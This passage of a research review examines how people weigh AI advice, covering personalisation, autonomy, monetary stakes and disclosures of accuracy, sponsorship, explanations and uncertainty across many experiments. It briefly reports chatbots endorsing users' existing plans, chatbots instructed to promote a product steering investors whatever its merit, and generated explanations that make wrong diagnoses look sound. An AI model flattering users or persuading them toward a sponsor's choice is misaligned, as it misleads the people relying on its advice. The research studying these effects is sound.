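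Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found the opposite at first. In their study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot started with a summary of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for a second, and no personal information for a third. On the first day, the two personalised groups reported being less receptive to the advice than the third group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Receptiveness then rose in every group, and the gap narrowed.

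The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't be the reason in the group with the conversation summaries, because no summaries existed yet on the first day. The researchers also note that both personalised chatbots were instructed how to personalise, which may have changed the advice itself.

At the end, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI that offered some impossible ideas. They believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible ideas than the third group. Tailoring may therefore modestly affect whether people act on personal advice, without making them less able to reject an obviously bad suggestion.

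By the last day of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. This suggests that people aren't generally reluctant to take personal matters to AI. But these participants had signed up to talk to a chatbot every day for a week, and they could be comfortable asking for advice without trusting it. Every group used a chatbot, so the study also can't show how comfort would have changed without one.

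### Reasons, recommendations and control

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examined what people want from an AI advisor on a personal question. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation, with replies from three AI advisors.

For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended going to the party because being there shows care. A second recommended going because it would help the participant's reputation. The third appealed to care but recommended staying at home, arguing that looking after a friendship includes not overextending oneself.

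When asked whom they would consult on a similar decision, participants chose the advisor that matched their values but not the expected decision 40 percent of the time. They chose the advisor that matched both 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29 percent of the time. This suggests that, to these participants, tailoring advice meant reasoning from what they cared about more than agreeing with them.

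One weakness of this interpretation is that the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the participant would do. Someone who values friendship may still think it sensible to miss one party, in which case the advisor that seemed to disagree with them actually agreed.

Participants then considered new tasks and could refuse all three advisors. They refused in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. Refusal rates were similar for personal tasks and tasks affecting other people. For consultation, participants refused 11 percent of the time on personal matters, such as an apology, and 13 percent on tasks affecting others, such as screening job candidates. When the AI would act for them, the figures were 37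 and 40 percent, respectively.

This fits one of the clearest patterns in the older research. Zehnle and colleagues found an average aversion of 0.28 to AIs with extensive autonomy and only 0.05 to those with limited autonomy. The amount of control people keep may therefore be a better predictor of their willingness to use AI than how personal the task is. Refusing to let an AI act is not necessarily underreliance, because a user who only consults it can still reject a bad suggestion.

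People with strong values were also more reluctant to consult an advisor. The third of participants who most clearly favoured one value over its rival declined to consult any advisor in 17 percent of choices, compared with 5 percent for the third with the weakest preferences. Like the confident planners in Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who already know what they think seem less interested in advice.

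### Resisting AI in principle, following it in conversation

The reviews found that people tend to prefer human advice on personal matters, yet most people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they took its advice. Both can be true of the same population. Suppose 60 out of 100 people with a problem would rather ask a friend, and the other 40 ask a chatbot. If 30 of those 40 follow its advice, a survey of all 100 would find that most prefer human advice, while a study of the chatbot's users would find that three quarters follow its advice.

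Self-selection of this kind can't fully explain Luettgau and colleagues' result, because they gave everyone a chatbot, though people who dislike AI may have been less likely to take part. People also face a different question once a conversation begins. They have a particular suggestion in front of them, usually with no rival advisor, so they need only decide whether it is good enough to try, rather than choose between kinds of advisor.

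Chatbots also weaken the objection that AI can't treat people as individuals, because they can ask about a user's family and change a recommendation when the user explains why it won't work. Most of the systems in Qin and colleagues' pool could do neither. People may therefore be less reluctant to use a chatbot for tasks that need tailoring, though the older studies give only weak support for this. Zehnle and colleagues found an aversion of 0.13 to AIs that took account of what made a person unique and 0.24 to the rest, but the difference was not reliable.

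Experience may raise people's opinion of the advisor. In Colombatto and colleagues' second study, people who received advice about an event became more confident in the AI's information about it, but not reliably so for a later event. Akbulut and colleagues found that people rated their chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over five days, whether or not it was personalised.

The same person can rely on a chatbot too little when deciding whether to ask it, and too much once it has answered. Someone who is confident or sceptical may never ask a chatbot that would have helped. If they do ask, their confidence has little effect on how much of the answer they copy, and they may miss what it left out. An experiment that makes everyone read the advice will tend to miss the under-reliance, and a study of willing users will leave out the people who never asked.

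Chatbots also adapt to their users, which makes their advice easy to act on. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT usually endorsed the user's plan. If something similar happens when people discuss careers or relationships, some people who say they followed the chatbot's advice had already decided to do what it recommended.

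## Do higher stakes make people more careful with AI advice?

In many experiments, people who followed bad advice lost little or nothing. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a tumour or a mortgage could lose a great deal, so it matters whether people take more care when more depends on the answer. Researchers use the word "stakes" for different things. Some pay people for right answers or fine them for wrong ones, some ask people to imagine a serious situation such as a life-threatening disease, and a few study decisions with real consequences. A result for one kind of stakes may not hold for another, because people might work harder to earn 20 cents but not care about an imaginary patient.

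Taking more care is also different from following less advice. If a chatbot is more likely to be right than its user, following it is the better choice whether a right answer earns 10 cents or $10,000. Higher stakes mainly change how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a one-minute check catches 80 percent of its errors. Each check has a 4 percent chance of catching an error. If a minute is worth 20 cents to the user, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $5 ($0.20/0.04). Sensible users would therefore check more as the stakes rose. They would follow wrong advice less often and right advice about as often as before, so their discrimination would improve.

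### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of payment when people could also decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong. The researchers picked details that online texts rarely mention so that the model would make something up. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, so the results don't show how often current chatbots mislead people about films.

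In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6 percent. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had recorded earlier. This time the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

In the other three experiments, about half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost anything by declining. In Experiment 2, the researchers explained this once at the start and asked people how confident they were in each answer. In Experiment 3, they repeated the payment rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged people to guess. Experiment 4 was the same as Experiment 3, except that the model's answer appeared automatically.

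| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI | Questions on which people asked the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 5.4 of 6 |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | 4.9 of 6 |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 5.3 of 6 |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 4.5 of 6 |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | shown automatically |
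| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | shown automatically |

Access to the model made people less accurate but much more confident. When no money was at stake, people in Experiment 2 rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the ratings were 37.7 and 73.5.

Payment made people rely on the model less. They asked for its advice on 9 percent fewer questions in Experiment 2 and 14 percent fewer in Experiment 3. In Experiments 3 and 4, payment raised accuracy by 5.5 and 7.2 points, but only among people who had AI. A plausible reason is that payment made some people less willing to give up a reasonable answer of their own for the model's.

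Even so, payment closed only a little over a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI in those two experiments. Under the payment rule in Experiment 3, people with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

These gains don't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the model was nearly always wrong and anyone who used it less would tend to do better. Suppose someone gets 30 percent of questions right alone, and payment cuts how often they follow a model from 90 to 80 percent, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy rises from 12 to 14 percent if the model is right 10 percent of the time, but falls from 88.5 to 82 percent if it is right 95 percent of the time. People who asked less often may have skipped the model only on questions they felt sure about, which would do less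 harm when the model is usually right. But an experiment where the model was almost never right can't show how they would have responded to right advice.

### Why payment did not bring back "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline questions more often, but less so when AI was available, because a ready answer would be hard to resist. This pattern did not appear in any of the three experiments. In Experiment 3, payment raised the share of questions declined by 8.9 points without AI and 6.2 points with it. In Experiment 4, the increases were 4.8 points without AI and 6.0 points with it. The gap between the two increases in each of these experiments could easily be due to chance.

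Experiment 2 was a poor test of the prediction because payment had no reliable effect on declining in either group, so there was little effect for AI to weaken. The researchers suspected that people had forgotten about the money, so they added the reminders. In Experiment 3, payment increased declining by a similar amount in both groups, and the researchers concluded that AI and payment affect declining largely independently.

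That conclusion depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. Unpaid people with AI declined so rarely that when payment raised the rate by about 6 points, declining became roughly five times as common. Among people without AI, payment made declining at most 1.3 times as common. Measured as a ratio, payment had a larger effect on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction. But paid people with AI still declined far less often than unpaid people without it.

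The confidence ratings suggest a simple reason. When the reward and the penalty are equal, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50 percent likely to be right. If p is that probability, the expected gain in cents is

expected gain = 10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20 × p − 10

which is positive when p is above 0.5. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 on average. If that rating roughly reflects how likely they thought they were to be right, answering looked like a good bet to them. A fine encourages people to act on their doubts, but most of these people had few doubts to act on.

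### Payment combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave's Study 3 used reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes right, so it can show whether people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got neither money for correct answers nor feedback.

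Payment and feedback together raised the override rate for the chatbot's wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, though people still followed more than half of it. The follow rate for right advice also rose slightly, from 87.6 to 92.2 percent. The gap between the follow rates for right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 points to about 35. General distrust of the chatbot would have lowered both rates, so people seem to have become better at spotting its errors.

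The study can't show whether the money or the feedback caused this, because everyone who got one also got the other. The money may have made people try harder. The feedback may have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes, and choosing a tempting wrong answer on one puzzle may also have led them to check for one on the next.

People with payment and feedback also got better at the puzzles themselves. On one puzzle that everyone answered without the chatbot, 64.2 percent of them were correct, compared with 42.4 percent of the others. Anyone who can solve a puzzle can also see when the chatbot gets it wrong, so some of the improvement in telling correct advice from incorrect advice may have little to do with how people judge AI.

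Payment and feedback also don't seem to have reduced the harm done by the faulty chatbot. People who received them solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, about 19 points below their score without it. The control group solved 30.7 percent, about 12 points below its score without the chatbot. The larger drop with payment and feedback could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

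Researchers would need to add a payment-only group and a feedback-only group to separate the two causes. Feedback could account for much of the effect, since students in Jones and colleagues' study learned from it to resist a bad advisor without being paid for correct answers. Payment alone had a fairly small effect on the film questions, though that task was very different.

### More effort, but no better use of advice

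In Haduong and Smith (2024), *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the threat of losing money made people slower but not much more accurate. The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw a verdict from a text classifier that was right half the time, and then gave a final answer. They earned $0.50 for each correct answer, and on a third of the reviews they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. They got no feedback after two practice reviews.

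When people could lose money, they spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who saw the verdict without an explanation kept their correct answers about 6 percent less often when the advice was wrong than they did with no money at risk, so the extra care may have made them slightly easier to mislead. The threat of a loss made people who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

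Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), compared the effect of stakes with the effect of a more competent advisor. In two experiments, with 44 and 55 people, participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and estimated which way most of them were heading. They then saw a simulated advisor's estimate and could change their own. One advisor was as accurate as the participant, and the other was more accurate. On some trials, a right answer was worth €20 and a wrong one cost €10. On others, the amounts were €1 and €0.50. Participants knew how accurate they and the advisor had been.

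Raising the stakes slowed people's final answers, from 3.56 to 4.31 seconds in the first experiment and from 3.51 to 3.68 in the second. It did not reliably change their accuracy or the weight they gave the advice. The advisor's competence had a much larger effect than the stakes.

| | Average weight of advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low stakes | 0.41 | 50% |
| First experiment, high stakes | 0.42 | 50% |
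| First experiment, equally good advisor | 0.35 | 45% |
| First experiment, better advisor | 0.49 | 55% |
| Second experiment, low stakes | 0.38 | 54% |
| Second experiment, high stakes | 0.39 | 55% |
| Second experiment, equally good advisor | 0.34 | 50% |
| Second experiment, better advisor | 0.43 | 59% |

A better advisor helped mainly because its advice was better, not because people used it more wisely. Introzzi calculated the best weight to give the advice in each trial, based on everything the participant knew at that point. With the better advisor, people came slightly closer to that weight in the first experiment but slightly further from it in the second. When Introzzi pooled the two experiments, higher stakes brought people reliably closer to the best weight, but by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

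Differences between the tasks may explain why extra effort helped Shaw and Nave's participants but not the people who judged hotel reviews or dots. A little arithmetic can show that a puzzle answer is wrong, but people judging hotel reviews without help do barely better than chance, and participants could not look at the dots again once they had vanished. Higher stakes may therefore help people tell good advice from bad only when extra effort gives them a way to find the error. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied both the stakes and how easily people could check the advice.

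### When the decision only sounds serious

Describing a decision as serious can change which advisor people prefer without making them better at judging advice. Jin and colleagues found that people prefer human advice more strongly when a decision feels close to their own lives. But seriousness alone doesn't predict this preference very well. In Zehnle and colleagues' review, aversion to AI was high in law and public safety but only about average in medicine. If a serious illness makes people prefer a doctor to a more accurate model, they are trusting the model too little, even if their choice feels responsible.

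People aren't always sceptical of a machine when a scenario involves a serious illness. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, cite an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the chance that patients in written cases had cancer. After seeing a cancer-risk algorithm's estimate, the doctors gave it an average weight of 0.54, well above the usual 0.39. But the algorithm had been validated, so its reputation may have mattered more than the seriousness of the disease.

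*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) varied both the severity of a disease and the size of a bonus. The 52 participants looked at pictures of block-shaped creatures and diagnosed an invented bone disease, first alone and then with advice from an image classifier that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild, and could earn a £1.50 bonus that shrank if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. The other group read that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and could earn £4.50 but had to get 90 percent right to keep all of it.

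The group with higher stakes spent longer on diagnoses with AI advice, but they were no more accurate and gave more wrong answers on the pictures that the AI got wrong. When participants' own answers had been right and the AI's was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33 percent of the time with higher stakes and 42 percent with lower stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may doubt their own judgement and defer to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility.

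That explanation is possible, but the study doesn't show that people took the imagined disease seriously. The median participant in both groups gave the diagnoses the highest importance rating, so the two descriptions may not have felt very different. The larger bonus and the harder target could also have produced the result by themselves.

### Larger sums and real consequences

The amounts in these experiments are too small to show how people behave when an error would have serious consequences. On the film questions, nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents. Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents per puzzle, plus a chance at $20. Introzzi offered €20 prizes, but they were worth far less than that to participants because he averaged them over all the high-stakes trials and capped pay for the whole session at €25. The second experiment had 78 high-stakes trials, so getting one right instead of wrong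 raised a participant's pay by about 38 cents (€30/78), before the cap.

Larger sums might have a stronger effect, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, and so might the risk of public embarrassment. They cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they were held accountable for their accuracy. But the size of the payment can't explain all the differences between the studies. For Haduong and Smith's participants, the difference between a right and a wrong answer was worth $1.30, much more than in the puzzle and film experiments, and they did not use the advice better.

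Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied decisions involving much larger sums on a Norwegian television game show, though all the advice came from people. The 49 contestants they analysed could win up to about $10,000 by estimating things like how far a cow walks in 24 hours. They could ask friends or family, celebrities, and viewers in their home town, whose estimates the show averaged. Contestants tended to ask for advice when more money was at stake, and gave it an average weight of 0.58, well above the average of 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, where most of the studies involved little or no money.

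Contestants with a lot to lose did not become warier of advice, but the prize money may not be the reason. They chose when to ask, faced unusually hard questions, and spoke to some of their advisors in front of a television audience, which could have made those advisors awkward to ignore. The home-town average may also have deserved a weight above 0.5, because it combined many people's estimates. The advice improved contestants' estimates only slightly, so the extra weight they gave it isn't evidence of better judgement.

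In some studies, people faced real consequences for using AI advice, but these studies rarely compare high stakes with low ones. The study of a European savings bank's customers comes closest to making that comparison. A human banker's involvement mattered more to the customers when investments were riskier, but the study doesn't show whether they were better at spotting bad advice when they had more to lose.

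The health workers at two Nigerian clinics were treating real patients, but they were barely selective about which of a language model's recommendations they followed. There was no low-stakes comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have been less careful with invented patients.

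## What happens when a system's accuracy, uncertainty or interests are disclosed?

A source label shows who gave the advice, but people have to guess how good the advice is. Other disclosures relate more directly to quality. A company could publish how often its chatbot is right, mark the answers most likely to be wrong, disclose that it earns a commission, or give reasons for each answer.

People can respond to this kind of information by relying on all advice more or less, or by getting better at telling right advice from wrong. A higher score doesn't reveal which has happened. On questions with two options,

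accuracy = share of advice that is right × follow rate for right advice + share that is wrong × override rate for wrong advice

Suppose a disclosure leads people to follow advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 5 points if the advice is right 75 percent of the time (7.5 gained and 2.5 lost), and falls by 5 points if it is right 25 percent of the time. In both cases, their ability to tell right advice from wrong hasn't changed.

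### How often the advisor is right

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told people how accurate an AI was at spotting liars. Their 545 American participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as a mountaineer, and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw GPT-4's guess for each and chose whether to submit it or their own. They earned a $3 bonus if one of their submitted guesses, picked at random, was right.

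The researchers picked the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned this figure before making their final choice.

| AI's accuracy | Told the accuracy? | First guesses right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| 20% | yes | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | no | 40% | 24% | 38% |
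| 40% | yes | 42% | 17% | 44% |
| 60% | no | 37% | 25% | 48% |
| 60% | yes | 36% | 23% | 46% |

People who knew that the AI was weak switched to its guesses less often. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure brought people advised by the weakest AI back to the accuracy they had on their own. Their accuracy fell from 30 to 25 percent without disclosure and stayed at 25 percent with it.

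But both groups finished with 25 percent of their answers right, so learning the weak AI's accuracy did not leave people with more right answers. The informed group's accuracy fell reliably less between first and final guesses, but its first guesses were worse, so it had fewer right answers to give up. That initial gap may be chance, since nobody knew anything about the AI at that point. The evidence of a benefit is a little better for the 40 percent AI, where informed participants started 2 points ahead and finished 6 points ahead.

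Disclosing the best AI's accuracy made no difference, probably because it was close to what participants already expected. Uninformed participants expected their AI to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever AI they had, and the best AI was right on exactly three.

They should have relied on that AI much more. They would have got 60 percent right by adopting all of its guesses, but even those who knew its accuracy got only 46 percent right. They were also about 60 percent confident in their own guesses, of which only 36 percent were right. Someone who thinks their own guess is as good as the AI's has no reason to switch when told its true accuracy. The fact-checkers who followed GPT-4o too little also overrated their own judgement.

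A single accuracy figure can help people choose a good advisor over a bad one, but it can't help them tell which of that advisor's answers are good, because the figure is the same for every answer.

### Who profits from the advice

Disclosing a conflict of interest might put people on their guard. Greubel and colleagues tested this in their experiment on index funds. Participants decided how much to put into a fund in each period, and then chose between two providers tracking the same index. One charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other a lower management fee at the end. What an investor gets back is

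final value = (amount paid in each period − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth factor

The growth factor depends on the index, so it is the same for both providers. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 4 percent, while provider B charges 3 and 1 percent. If someone pays in 100, A leaves 99 × 0.96, or about 95.0, and B leaves 97 × 0.99, or about 96.0, so B is better whatever the index does. If someone pays in 50, A leaves 47.0 and B leaves 46.5, so A is better. One provider was always worse whatever the index did, but participants couldn't easily see which.

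Researchers told a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen provider. The chatbot moved people's choices strongly towards that provider, whether it was the better or the worse one.

Another group used a chatbot that supposedly came from their bank. A participant playing the bank earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider, and the investors knew the bank had this interest. The chatbot influenced them about as much as the neutral one did. The disclosure had no clear effect on the influence of either helpful or harmful advice, though ideally it would have weakened only the influence of the harmful advice.

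Part of the reason may be that an investor who knows which product the bank wants to sell still doesn't know whether that product is bad. In this experiment, it was sometimes the better choice. To benefit from the disclosure, investors had to doubt the recommendation and compare the fees themselves, even though the chatbot offered a ready-made comparison. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which persuasive chatbots led people to select more sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

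These investors made a one-off choice in an experiment, and people might be warier of a bank that had already sold them something expensive. But the results provide little evidence that a line about commissions is enough to protect customers from a persuasive chatbot.

### The reasons for an answer

An explanation can in principle let people judge the grounds for an answer instead of taking it on trust. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for people without medical training. Each of 623 participants decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They did this with and without help from an image classifier that was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the classifier's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a written explanation by GPT-4V, an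 OpenAI model that can analyse images. Of two more groups, one saw a heat map of the image and the other saw pictures of similar cases.

| Change in accuracy with AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation made people agree with right advice about 5 points more often than the verdict alone did, and with wrong advice about 6.5 points more often. It therefore increased their trust without helping them spot errors.

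Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If q is that share, the explanation adds 4.8 × q points and subtracts 6.5 × (1 − q), and the two are equal when q is about 58 percent. Above that level, people would do better with the explanation, assuming they reacted in the same way. The classifier was right 83 percent of the time, so people did better with the explanation, though the overall differences between the kinds of explanation could be due to chance. Participants would have done better still by copying the classifier every time, since they averaged 75.8 percent with its help across all groups.

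GPT-4V had to explain the classifier's diagnosis even when it was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a standard sign of melanoma, so the explanation looked sound to someone with no training. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs and more often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

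### Do experts see through bad explanations?

Doctors should be harder to mislead. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The physicians' first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

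The evidence that physicians resisted the AI's wrong suggestions is weaker than it looks. On average, they got only about one case in nine right on their own, so they had few right answers to abandon. The task was also open-ended, so a physician could follow bad advice by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, and accuracy wouldn't change. The lay participants had only two options, so their score fell whenever the advice led them to give up a right answer.

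The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task. They classed anyone who was right only on cases where the AI was right as deferential, and more of the students than of the physicians fell into this group. That fits the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI. But someone who couldn't have diagnosed the cases the AI got wrong even without its advice would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects skill.

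In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The explanations did not improve the physicians' accuracy, which rose less with a written explanation than with the AI's verdict alone, though this difference could be chance. The written explanation did seem to give them a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with it and 0.08 without AI. Doctors who know which of their diagnoses are uncertain can ask for a second opinion on those.

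This benefit may depend on when the explanation appears. When physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before giving their own, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. But their final accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Showing how the system reached its verdict

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a more detailed kind of disclosure on 240 people in Germany and Austria. The participants used photographs and technical specifications to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them and was right on 75 percent of the cars.

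One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The researchers expected the separate verdicts to work as a warning, since people could see when the two conflicted.

Accuracy rose from 61.8 percent in the group with the least information to 66.9 percent in the group with the most. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, but the share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 56.2 to 64.6 percent. People were therefore almost no better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between the two shares was about 12 points with the least information and 13 with the most.

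People's scores went up because they followed the model more often and the model was usually right. If it had been right on only 40 percent of the cars and people had responded in the same way, the extra detail would have lowered their accuracy by about 1 point.

When the separate verdicts on a car agreed, people who saw both followed right advice more often (80.0 percent of the time rather than 70.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0 percent rather than 37.5). When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them changed almost nothing, so people didn't treat disagreement as a warning.

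On the cars used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the model was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Participants were therefore wrong to find agreement reassuring, though they had no way of knowing this. In many real systems, disagreement probably does go with more errors, and people might learn from feedback to use it as a warning. But both verdicts came from the same model, so people had less reason to be reassured than if two independent experts had agreed. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading and their own as independent evidence.

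### "I'm not sure, but..."

A system can also express doubt about a particular answer. In an early experiment on this, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers, four right and four wrong, that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023.

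One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For two other groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to half of the answers, using the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI.

People who saw the AI's plain answers got 63.9 percent of the questions right, compared with 67.9 percent when the AI expressed doubt impersonally and 72.8 percent when it did so in the first person. Only the first-person group did reliably better than the group with plain answers. People without AI got 74.2 percent, so expressing doubt at most offset the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

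Kim and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the wording of a system's doubts matters, but people who saw first-person doubts and people who saw impersonal ones did not differ reliably in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI. The clearest difference was in how much they wanted to use the system, which they rated at 2.91 out of 5 after first-person doubts and 3.36 after impersonal ones. First-person wording might therefore make people warier of the system as a whole, which would be a drawback if they already trusted it too little.

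The table shows how these doubts and the extra detail about used cars affected how often people followed right and wrong advice. Each cell gives the rate without the disclosure first, then the rate with it.

| Disclosure | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 36 → 41 points |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal doubt | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 28 → 31 points |
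| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separate verdicts and explanations | 68% → 77% | 56% → 65% | 12 → 13 points |

The expressions of doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, even though the researchers had added them at random, so answers with a doubt were no more likely to be wrong. The doubts probably prompted people to check, and people who check will usually keep a right answer but may find the mistake in a wrong one. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search on about 34 percent of the answers with a doubt and 23 percent of the others.

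The improvement is small, though, and comes from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions. Some participants also interpreted the system's expressions of uncertainty in ways that wouldn't lead them to check its answers. One thought the system was trying to avoid responsibility for being wrong, and another thought it was programmed to add a caveat to any medical advice.

Bo and colleagues found less benefit when they compared three ways of making people more careful with GPT-4o's advice. Their 400 participants worked on the law-school logic questions and the jars of chickpeas and jellybeans. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the parts of the answer where the model was less certain, and some saw reasoning without a stated answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, so people became more cautious but not much better at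 judging the advice. One possible reason is that participants had nothing to look up, so anyone who doubted an estimate of the number of jellybeans could only fall back on their own guess.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the warnings did tend to appear on wrong answers. They asked 120 people to compare three pairs of SUVs using a search tool built on GPT-3, an earlier model than the one in their first experiment. A language model calculates a probability for each fragment of text it might write next. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. Some people saw only red warnings, some also saw green on the more probable measurements, and some saw no colours.

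In the third comparison, the model tended to get the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space wrong. There, 26 percent of people who saw no colours chose the right vehicle, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red warnings and 58 percent of those who saw both colours. All three groups did about equally well on the first two comparisons, where the model was mostly right. The colours therefore helped people catch errors without making them distrust correct answers.

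The colours did so mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people without colours, 19 started both the second and third comparisons by asking the tool for the full answer. It gave all 19 the right answer on the second and the wrong one on the third, and only 2 asked a useful follow-up question on either. Among people with colours who started the same way, 5 of 24 followed up on the second comparison and 15 of 31 on the third, so they checked more than twice as often when the answer was wrong.

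Two features of the design made the warnings look more useful than they might be elsewhere. The researchers chose an error that the model tended to make with low confidence, so the red usually appeared in the right place. On the third comparison, they also gave the tool the correct measurements after the first query, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, or assign the mistake a high probability, so that no red warning appears. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40 percent of the people who saw the colours chose the wrong vehicle.

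### When a warning helps people sort good advice from bad

An example can show why warnings worked better in some of these experiments than in others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and attaches warnings to 20 of its answers. A user would get 60 percent of the questions right working alone and 95 percent right by looking up the answers. A well-aimed system puts 12 of the warnings on wrong answers and 8 on right ones, while a system that warns at random puts 4 on wrong answers and 16 on right ones. The table shows how many questions the user gets right by accepting every answer that has no warning and handling the rest in different ways.

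| Warnings | Follows the model anyway | Uses own judgement | Looks up the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aimed | 80 | 84 | 91 |
| Random | 80 | 76 | 83 |

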